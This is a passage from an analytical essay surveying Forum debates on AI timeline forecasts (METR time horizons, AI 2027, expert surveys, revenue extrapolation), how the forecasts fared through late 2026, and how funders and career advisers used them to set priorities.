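The third row shows that under steady doubling, an AI that can only do one-second tasks is almost four years further from doing tasks that take a working year than an AI that can do one-hour tasks. Under the accelerating curve, it is only nine months further away. The date on that curve depends mostly on how fast the doubling time shrinks, which nobody had measured well, and little on current ability, which METR had measured.

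Michelle Ma replied on the Forum that flawed models can still guide action. Someone choosing a career or a grant this year can't wait for a validated model, and ignoring *AI 2027* means relying on some other forecast, often one that nobody has written down. This is a fair point about decisions, but it doesn't make the model more accurate. The argument is strongest for choices that make sense across a wide range of timelines.

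The AI Futures Project later acknowledged much of the problem. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) wrote that the method had "huge weaknesses". They said it was unclear what time horizon would amount to full automation of coding, or whether any finite horizon would, and that disagreement about the acceleration led to vastly different dates.

They added two other methods, one based on revenue and one on "uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers. The simplest uplift model assumes that the excess of uplift over 1 grows exponentially. Kokotajlo estimated that uplift was 2 in August 2026, that the excess doubled every five months, and that coding would be fully automated at an uplift of 20. The excess must therefore grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and gives May 2028. This model avoids the infinite curve,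 but its inputs are still uncertain. Staff surveys at Anthropic gave an uplift of 4 in April 2026, while a METR study found 1.04 to 1.2, which METR said was probably too low.

All three methods gave similar dates, but the forecasters disagreed. Kokotajlo's median date for automated coding was November 2027, Halstead's was January 2029 and Lifland's was January 2030. Lifland gave a 90% chance that it would happen by 2070.

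### Why researchers gave both 2047 and 2116

In late 2023, the research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences. It asked some of them when unaided machines would be able to do every *task* better and more cheaply than human workers. Their combined forecast gave a 50% chance by 2047. It asked others when machines could be built to carry out every *occupation* better and more cheaply than human workers, and their combined forecast gave a 50% chance by 2116.

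Both questions were about what would be feasible, not when employers would adopt it, so the 69-year gap between the answers can't be a considered view about how long adoption will take. An occupation is made up of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able to do every occupation. The answers of 2047 for tasks and 2116 for occupations are therefore inconsistent, and quoting only one of them hides this. Respondents may picture a whole job, such as surgery, as harder than the sum of its parts, or they may think of different obstacles when a question mentions occupations.

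The Forecasting Research Institute tried to do better with its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which repeatedly surveys AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. On the Forum, titotal and Yarrow Bouchard both criticised its design. Bouchard also argued more broadly that survey answers depend heavily on choices that the designers expect not to matter. In one case Bouchard cited, two ways of posing a question gave answers that differed by a factor of 750,000. Bouchard doubted that readers could learn much from such surveys.

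People who expect AI soon also have reservations about surveys. In another of the Institute's surveys, economists considered a scenario in which AI outperforms top humans in research, coding and leadership by 2030. They still forecast economic growth of only 3.5% a year by 2050, with 55% of adults in the labour force, down from 61% today. Stefan Schubert, a researcher who usually gives expert surveys a lot of weight, suspected that the economists had not fully taken in the scenario or thought much about AI and growth. Commenters on his post objected that the sample seemed to consist of economists who work on AI, and that without AI they might have expected growth of about 1.75%, so 3.5% would mean that AI doubled it. The forecasts also don't show that the economists had long timelines, since they were told to assume the technology would arrive.

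### Which trends to extend, and how far

In 2025, Ege Erdil, then at Epoch AI, used trends to argue for longer timelines. He estimated the wages for all work that people could do remotely at roughly $20 trillion a year worldwide, and asked when AI revenue might reach that level. Nvidia's revenue would reach it in seven or eight years if it kept growing at its recent rate. But fast growth usually slows, as it did for internet companies, whose revenue doubled every year in the 1990s before its growth slowed tenfold. Allowing for a slowdown, Erdil's median estimate was that all remote work would be automated in about 20 years, with a 30% chance of this happening within ten.

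Erdil and the *AI 2027* team disagreed most about whether AI could speed up its own development through better software alone. He thought ideas were only one bottleneck, because testing them takes large amounts of computing power and data. He gave about a 10% chance that algorithmic progress would speed up tenfold over the next decade without much growth in computing power. He also expected AI to lose its cost advantage on harder work. Computers are billions of times faster than people at arithmetic, but he put their advantage at less than tenfold on the research tasks AI agents could do in 2025.

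James Fodor, a cognitive science researcher, disputed the evidence that AI was close to human ability. Psychologists check whether an intelligence test predicts performance on other tasks, but few people had done this for AI benchmarks. Models often failed when researchers altered familiar problems, and some had been trained on the test questions. On one new set of mathematics problems, the best model scored 25% and all the others under 5%. Fodor also cited a large Danish survey in which AI had changed workers' earnings and hours by less than 1%.

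Fodor was replying to an essay by Will MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse. One of the two agreed that benchmark scores don't necessarily carry over to real work, but defended extrapolating from past trends. Training computation had grown about a hundred-millionfold since the design behind today's language models appeared, and performance had followed regular trends for almost as long. Someone who knew only that, he argued, should expect the trends to continue for a while, though not forever.

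By May 2026 Schubert thought the burden of proof had shifted. METR's latest estimate was that the time horizon doubled every three months. A commenter calculated that at this rate AI would be able to handle month-long tasks in ten months, because one recent model had a horizon of at least 16 hours and reaching a working month of about 160 hours would take 3.3 more doublings. Schubert acknowledged that METR's tasks are unusually well defined and that real jobs are messier. He put more weight on revenue, because people who pay for AI and use it every day are in a good position to judge its value.

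Bouchard answered that a trend without a causal explanation is of little use for prediction. Anthropic's annualized revenue had grown 300-fold in three years, from $100 million to $30 billion. At that rate it would reach $9 trillion in 2029 and $2.7 quadrillion in 2032, about 24 times the current output of the world economy. A sandwich chain growing at 15% a year would also outgrow the US economy eventually if its growth never slowed. Anthropic's trend has to break at some point, and the chart doesn't show when. Bouchard argued that using the impossible later figures as evidence for AGI is circular, since only someone who already expects AGI would expect the trend to continue that far.

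One commenter argued that revenue from language models measures how useful they are, and that the more useful they become, the more they resemble AGI. On this argument, the revenue trend doesn't need to continue for long. Another commenter estimated that AI revenue of $1 trillion to $3 trillion a year, still growing strongly, would be fairly strong evidence of AGI or something close to it. This causal link answers the charge of blind extrapolation, but the argument still assumes that revenue will grow by another factor of ten or more.

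Later figures partly support both sides. Commenters put Anthropic's annualized revenue near $45 billion in early May 2026, and by September it was around $65 billion. If those figures are comparable, growth had slowed to about threefold a year, less than half the average pace of the previous three years. So Bouchard was right to warn against extending the steepest part of the curve. But threefold growth would still take annualized revenue past $500 billion within two years, which is hard to reconcile with very long timelines.

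Some users offered to settle such disputes with bets. Bouchard offered a $20 charity bet that Anthropic's revenue rate would be under $200 billion on 1 June 2027. Vasco Grilo, a regular critic of short timelines, offered bets of up to $10,000 against them or their supposed consequences. As in the interest rate debate, winnings may be worthless to someone who is right about transformative AI. A bet on an earlier sign of progress, such as revenue, mostly avoids this problem.

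### The record to late 2026

Todd's October 2026 scoring is the broadest check on these forecasts. He joined the LEAP panel in August 2025, so some of the entries are his own.

| Measure | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a test of hard mathematics | Todd: 32% by end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd: 23% by end of 2026 | 53% by end of 2025 |
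| Task length at which AI succeeds 80% of the time | Most forecasters: 3 hours by end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
| Work tasks done with AI assistance | Most forecasters: 4% by end of 2025 | 5.7% |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Yearly revenue rate of the largest AI company | *AI 2027*: $38 billion in September 2026 | About $65 billion |

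Forecasts were furthest off in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median estimate for when AI would solve a famous open problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, was about 2054. According to Todd, AI seems to have solved a Millennium Prize problem in September 2026, and by October it had solved hundreds of other important open problems. This undercuts Fodor's argument from weak mathematical performance. His point about the wider economy has held up better. Todd and most other forecasters had expected no large effect on GDP or employment by then, and there was none.

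*AI 2027* has been fairly accurate for such an aggressive scenario. In August its authors judged that events were moving at 70 to 90% of the pace they had described. This is evidence against dismissing the scenario's dates, as some readers did because of titotal's critique, but it doesn't show that the accelerating curve was sound, since a poor model can give a good date.

The AI Futures Project then shortened its timelines again. In November 2026 METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, and guessed that AI caused roughly 80% of the speed-up. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) inferred that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7, five months earlier than in the *AI 2027* scenario. Less than three months before, the chance of this had been under 4% in even the most aggressive version of their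 model.

All of them now expected a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027. They define this as roughly the point at which a company would rather lose all its human researchers than replace its AI ones with the best people in the world. They also gave a 35 to 65% chance that AI would be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028. Most of their simple extrapolations pointed to the second half of 2027, and one pointed to mid-2028. Their main model, restricted to runs that matched the 1.7 figure, gave February 2027.

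Lifland and colleagues cautioned that their forecast assumes nobody deliberately slows AI development by much. They published quickly and warned of possible modelling errors, though they doubted that any would change the main conclusion. They also noted that one of the extrapolations uses employees' own reports of how much AI helps them, which may be too optimistic. They had not worked out why their earlier model had been so far off. The biggest reason for the change was METR's estimate of the speed-up at one company, but METR would not have been surprised by a true figure anywhere between 1.3 and 3 times.

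## How forecasts were used to set priorities

Funders and career advisers have to act on forecasts years before anyone can score them. Several organisations that Forum users rely on said that AI timelines affected their plans, and two of them offered prizes for arguments that would change their minds. It is usually easier to show that decision-makers had a forecast than that it changed their decision.

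### Paying to be proved wrong

Cotra's report mattered a lot to Open Philanthropy. In a passage reproduced on the wiki page *Ajeya Cotra*, Scott Alexander put the foundation's funds at $20 billion, probably most of the money in AI safety. In January 2021, Cotra told Forum users that she was trying to estimate how much existential risk the "last long-termist dollar" could remove, meaning the least valuable grant still worth making for the sake of the long-term future. By 2024, she was leading Open Philanthropy's grantmaking in technical AI safety, according to the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours.

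Yudkowsky makes a stronger claim in *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*. He recalls staff telling him that Cotra's report and one by Joe Carlsmith on power-seeking AI represented the foundation's view, and that the foundation would rely on that view in deciding whether to fund MIRI, the AI safety institute Yudkowsky co-founded. This is one person's memory of a conversation, so it is weak evidence that the forecast determined any particular grant.

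On 23 September 2022 the Future Fund, a grantmaking programme of the FTX Foundation, offered prizes of $15,000 to $1.5 million for analysis that informed its assumptions about AI. It said better answers could redirect hundreds of millions of dollars. The fund started from a 20% chance of AGI by January 2043. It defined AGI as AI that could do any human job for $25 an hour or less, or that transformed the world as much. An entrant who moved the fund's estimate to 10% or 45% would win $500,000, and one who moved it below 3% or above 75% would win $1.5 million. The fund offered similar prizes for changing its estimate of the chance that humanity would lose control of AGI with catastrophic results, which it put at 15%.

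The starting figures came from Nick Beckstead, who ran the fund and cited Cotra's report among his sources. He explained that large changes in probability would affect the fund's work much more clearly than small ones. This implies that it was not worth half a million dollars to the fund to settle whether the chance was 20% or 30%.

Critics questioned whether the money should go to forecasts. The Forum post *Is AI forecasting a waste of effort on the margin* objected that the contest could draw people away from AI safety work. It also pointed out that a cheap way to make AI safe would lower the fund's estimate of the risk.

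The experiment never finished because FTX filed for bankruptcy that autumn. The fund's staff resigned, and Beckstead wrote that the prizes would very probably go unpaid.

Open Philanthropy (2023) followed in March with a similar but smaller contest, worth $225,000 across six prizes. Entrants addressed either the probability of AGI by 2043 or the probability of catastrophe if AGI arrived by 2070. Judges gave two-thirds of the marks for considerations that changed their beliefs and one-third for clarifying the concepts. The judges were colleagues at one foundation, but their estimates for AGI by 2043 ranged from about 10% to about 45%, a difference as large as the change in probability that the Future Fund had thought would alter its strategy.

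All the judges worked for Open Philanthropy. The philosopher David Thorstad argued in the comments that such a like-minded panel would probably confirm its own views. The organisers replied that they wanted to update their own thinking, and that outsiders could not easily judge whether an entry did that. This is a sensible way to run a contest for internal use, but it makes the results weak evidence about which arguments are right.

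Schukraft reported 135 entries in *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest*. One of the two $50,000 first prizes went to Chow, Halperin and Mazlish for their argument from interest rates. Open Philanthropy separately gave the Forecasting Research Institute $75,000 for its 2022 tournament, which Open Philanthropy called the best recent challenge to its own views on AI. Schukraft warned that the judges did not endorse everything in the winning essays, and sometimes liked a clear argument for a conclusion they rejected. The announcement did not mention any change to the judges' probabilities or to grants.

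### A careers organisation changes course

In the best-documented case, 80,000 Hours told Forum users on 20 March 2025 that it would concentrate on helping people make the arrival of AGI go well. Its first reason was that AGI was plausible by 2030, much sooner than most of its staff would have predicted five years earlier. It also thought there was limited time to influence AGI before laws and norms were fixed.

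80,000 Hours had already ranked AI as the world's most pressing problem since 2016, but the forecast led it to put less effort into everything else. It kept its older articles online but stopped planning new ones on subjects unrelated to AGI, set a higher standard for listing other jobs, and put more staff time into finding people for AI roles. It would do almost no research into careers in other fields.

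One reader welcomed the AI work but wanted it launched under a new name, with the old brand still covering many causes, because no newer project could quickly replace its 13 years of reputation and search traffic. A staff member answered that the main question was how to use the staff and website they already had, and that the site did not convey how urgent they thought AI was. Another reader asked for a public commitment to change back if AI investment or progress fell below a stated level by 2030. 80,000 Hours had said it would identify signs that the plan was going wrong, but it gave no figures for any.

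### Probability and leverage

Suppose an action would do an amount of good V(t) if AI arrives at date t, and the chance of that date is P(t). The expected value of the action is the sum over all the dates:

expected value = P(t₁)V(t₁) + P(t₂)V(t₂) + … + P(tₙ)V(tₙ)

Forum writers call the second factor leverage, meaning how much good a given effort does if AI arrives at a given time. Because the two factors multiply, the most likely date is not necessarily the best one to plan for. By Toby Ord's reading of Kokotajlo's forecast in early 2026, there was a 28% chance of AI matching top human experts during the current US presidential term and a 35% chance during the next. If a project that helps only if AI arrives this term would do twice as much good in that case as another project would do if AI arrived next term, the only case where it helps, the first would be worth 0.28 × 2 = 0.56, compared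 with 0.35 for the second.

Many people on the Forum assumed that leverage is highest if AI comes soon, because few people are working on the problem and the danger is greater. In Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a research note published in January, the philosopher William MacAskill and his co-author Mia Taylor questioned this. They compared worlds in which AI research becomes fully automated by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045, and separated two ways of doing good:

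takeover impact = reduction in the chance of an AI takeover × value of the future without a takeover

trajectory impact = improvement in the future without a takeover × chance of avoiding a takeover

The usual argument for short timelines covers only the first term of the first line. Preventing a takeover is worth less if the future is likely to go badly for other reasons, such as a small group seizing power. MacAskill and Taylor each estimated the chance of reaching a future close to the best possible one, assuming no AI takeover.

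| Estimate by | If AI research is fully automated by the end of 2027 | By the end of 2035 | By the end of 2045 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taylor | 0.21 | 0.27 | 0.14 |
| MacAskill | 0.044 | 0.068 | 0.043 |

MacAskill's and Taylor's estimates of the chance of a good outcome differ by a factor of three to five, mostly because MacAskill is far more pessimistic about whether the people in charge would have good enough values. Both estimates are highest for 2035. A sudden takeoff in 2027 gives a company or government more opportunity to grab power, and by 2045 China is more likely to be in the lead, which both thought would make a good outcome less likely. Taylor described several of her inputs as guesses she could not fully explain. The table also seems to contain an error, since her four factors for 2045 multiply to 0.16 instead of 0.14, but correcting it still leaves 2035 highest.

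On these figures, the future is worth 30 to 50% more in the 2035 world than in the 2027 world. Someone who could cut the risk of takeover by one percentage point in the 2035 world should therefore focus on the 2027 world only if they could cut the risk by about 1.3 to 1.5 points in that world. Forethought considers it plausible that experienced researchers and policymakers who can start immediately meet that condition.

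For funders trying to prevent a takeover, however, the note recommends planning for a date nearer 2035. A field can't usefully absorb tens of billions of dollars in two years, while a slower transition might let donors pay for large amounts of AI labour to do safety research. The effective altruism community has also historically grown by 10 to 25% a year, and eight more years at those rates would make it two to six times larger. The note tentatively suggests 2045 for people working on how good the future would be without a takeover, because humanity is more likely to have avoided a takeover if the transition comes that late, so their work is more likely to matter.

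### Ord's slow projects and Greenblatt's reply

In March 2026 Ord argued on the Forum that most people should not take a side in the debate between short and long timelines. He reasoned that well-informed experts disagree too much for anyone to be confident in a narrow range of years, and that many of these experts give wide ranges. His own forecast was for AI that could take over the world if its goals were wrong and that was doubling the pace of scientific and technological progress. His median was 2038, with an 80% interval from 3 to 100 years away.

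Ord wanted governments to prepare much more for an early arrival. He compared a minister who picks the most convenient date in the credible range to a mayor who hears that the local volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year and carries on as if it won't. He thought the AI safety community, which was already hedging against early arrival, might be making the opposite mistake by neglecting work that takes five years or more to produce results.

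Ord's main example was a book, which takes about five years to plan, sell, write, publish and begin to influence people. He gave a one in five chance that transformative AI would arrive within five years. If the book is worthless in that case but otherwise unaffected, its expected value is 20% lower than it would be with no deadline. That loss is small when a person's best project may be several times better than their second best. New research fields and organisations can grow for decades. Giving What We Can, which Ord and MacAskill started in 2009 to encourage giving to effective charities, had more than 10,000 members by 2026.

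The 80% figure is probably a little high, because a book that appears in year five has little time to have an effect if AI arrives in year six. Ord also said that the chance of being too late is only one reason to discount slower work, and that another is that AI safety is likely to be more neglected now than later, which makes immediate work more valuable. Allowing for these discounts, he guessed that someone whose best option took 5 to 10 years to produce results should stick with it about half the time.

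Plans for a late arrival also have to account for how the world will change before then. If AI comes in 2035, the US will have had at least one new president, today's leading AI companies may have failed, and China may make its own advanced chips. Ord concluded that people should be less willing to compromise their values to please whoever is in power now, and spend less time on daily AI news.

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, accepted the wide distribution but still thought most people should focus on short timelines. He gave roughly a 25% chance that AI research would be fully automated within two and a half years and a 50% chance within five. He expected each person's work to have more effect if timelines were short, because fewer people would be working on the problem, the technology and companies would resemble today's, and the risk would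 be greater. He also thought people tend to think more clearly about concrete, nearby problems. Finally, he thought work aimed at short timelines would usually still be useful if AI came late, and that the reverse was less likely.

If Ord's book would come too late to help once AI research is automated, Greenblatt's numbers would reduce its expected value to about half. The book could still be the right choice for someone whose next best option was less than half as good. The AI Futures Project's November 2026 forecasts, which came after this exchange, would reduce the value further.

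Not everyone agrees that more risk means more leverage, because effort changes the outcome most when success and failure are about equally likely. If early arrival would almost certainly end in disaster, a person might do more good by preparing for later dates, when success is a real possibility. Greenblatt's argument is strongest for people who think early arrival would be dangerous but not hopeless.

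MacAskill and Taylor also say experienced safety researchers should focus on AI arriving early, so the dispute is narrower than it looks. Greenblatt said he was most sympathetic to the objection that much more effort should go into making the future good, work that may have more leverage if AI arrives later. He was not convinced by this objection, but was very unsure.

Another commenter doubted Ord's claim that the community was already hedging. The commenter argued that researchers who study problems other than alignment (making AI pursue the goals people intend) almost never ask how anyone would solve those problems if AI arrived soon.

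### Should you get the master's degree?

Trevor Levin turned the argument into a calculation in a June 2026 post on Multiplier, which the Forum's team copied to the site. He imagines someone deciding whether to take a master's in public policy from January 2027 to December 2028. The degree would make them 40% more effective each year until the end of 2036 and make no difference after that. For simplicity, he assumes they have no impact while studying.

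If every year before transformative AI counts equally and nothing counts afterwards, the student gives up two years of work and then gains 0.4 of a year's work annually. The degree therefore makes up for the lost work five years after it ends, at the end of 2033. Levin assumed the same date as the median for transformative AI's arrival, so planning around the median makes studying and working equally valuable.

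Levin objected to treating the arrival of transformative AI as a deadline after which nothing matters. He argued that people will make important decisions about AI before and after that point, and proposed weighting each period by its share of them. He started from rough weights that Greenblatt had endorsed in conversation, then adjusted them for leverage, counting work before 2029 three times as heavily as work from 2029 to 2036, and work after 2036 one-third as heavily.

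| Period | Share of important decisions | Share after adjusting for leverage | Impact with the degree, relative to no degree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2029 | 15% | 44% | 0 |
| 2029–2032 | 25% | 24% | 1.4 |
| 2033–2036 | 20% | 19% | 1.4 |
| After 2036 | 40% | 13% | 1 |

If the student's total impact without the degree is 100, the first set of weights gives a total of 1.4 × 25 + 1.4 × 20 + 40 = 103 with the degree, a slight gain. The second set gives about 73, so the student would do better to skip the degree and start work.

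The leverage adjustment changes whether the degree is worthwhile, and it is the least certain part of the calculation. Multiplier describes the multipliers as a crude reuse of median answers to a slightly different question in an internal 2024 Coefficient Giving survey, and says they may be totally wrong. But a much smaller bonus for early work than the threefold one would give the same result. Starting from Greenblatt's weights, the degree stops being worthwhile once work before 2029 counts more than 1.2 times as much as work in the following eight years. The discount on work after 2036 makes no difference, because the degree has no effect by then.

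The assumption that students have no impact while studying matters more. The leader of PauseAI US, which lobbies for a halt to frontier AI development, pointed out in another Forum discussion that a PhD student can find time to organise other students. With Levin's final weights, the master's student would need to do about 60% as much good as a full-time worker during the two years for the degree to break even.

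### Whether timelines matter to decisions at all

Some Forum users thought this effort was misplaced. Miles Brundage, who was then working on policy at OpenAI, argued in *Why AGI Timeline Research Discourse Might Be Overrated* (2022) that forecasters had already done their most useful work by showing that AGI this century was a serious possibility. He and his colleagues had correctly expected large improvements in language and image generation between 2020 and 2022, but he found this had not helped them prepare very much, because they still had to study each system and persuade other organisations to act. He thought better risk assessment, competent people in government and basic safety research were worth having on any plausible timeline.

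The leader of PauseAI US put the case more bluntly in 2025, arguing that anyone whose plan changes with each new forecast has probably chosen a fragile plan. She had seen people abandon projects that would peak in 2029, spend months looking for something faster, and find something worse. In her view, they forgot that a project does some good before it peaks and that AI might arrive after the median forecast date. *Forecasting is way overrated and we should stop funding it*, written by a forecaster who once ranked first on the prediction site Manifold, argued that the effective altruism movement should stop paying for forecasting.

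These critics are right that small updates matter little. Moving a median forecast from 2031 to 2032 should change very few careers, and a policy for mass unemployment looks much the same whether it is needed in five years or seven. But larger differences affect some choices. One commenter replied to the PauseAI US leader that timelines help determine which US administration to lobby, whether to go to graduate school, and whether safety research on today's models will apply to the models that matter. Brundage himself later changed his mind about forecasting because he came to think most policymakers won't act until someone credibly shows them that the matter is urgent.

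Carl Shulman, a researcher who has written widely on AI risk, gave the best answer in a comment on Brundage's post, arguing that timelines affect how to spend money. Backing a leading AI lab could use up all of the movement's funds, he wrote, and expensive work against pandemics, such as developing protective equipment, also has to compete with AI projects for money. If a project is useful only if AGI arrives within ten years, doubling the chance of that doubles the amount worth spending on it. Short timelines also reduce the value of slow projects in other fields. A technology that takes 30 years to have an effect loses more than half its value if the median forecast for AGI is 20 years away. Brundage doubted that the case for funding a lab was as sensitive to timelines as Shulman suggested, but said he would probably include it as a prominent counterexample in a rewrite. The judges in Open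 Philanthropy's contest gave estimates for AGI by 2043 that ranged from 10% to 45%. By Shulman's rule, the highest estimate would justify spending 4.5 times as much as the lowest on a project that is useful only if AGI arrives by then.
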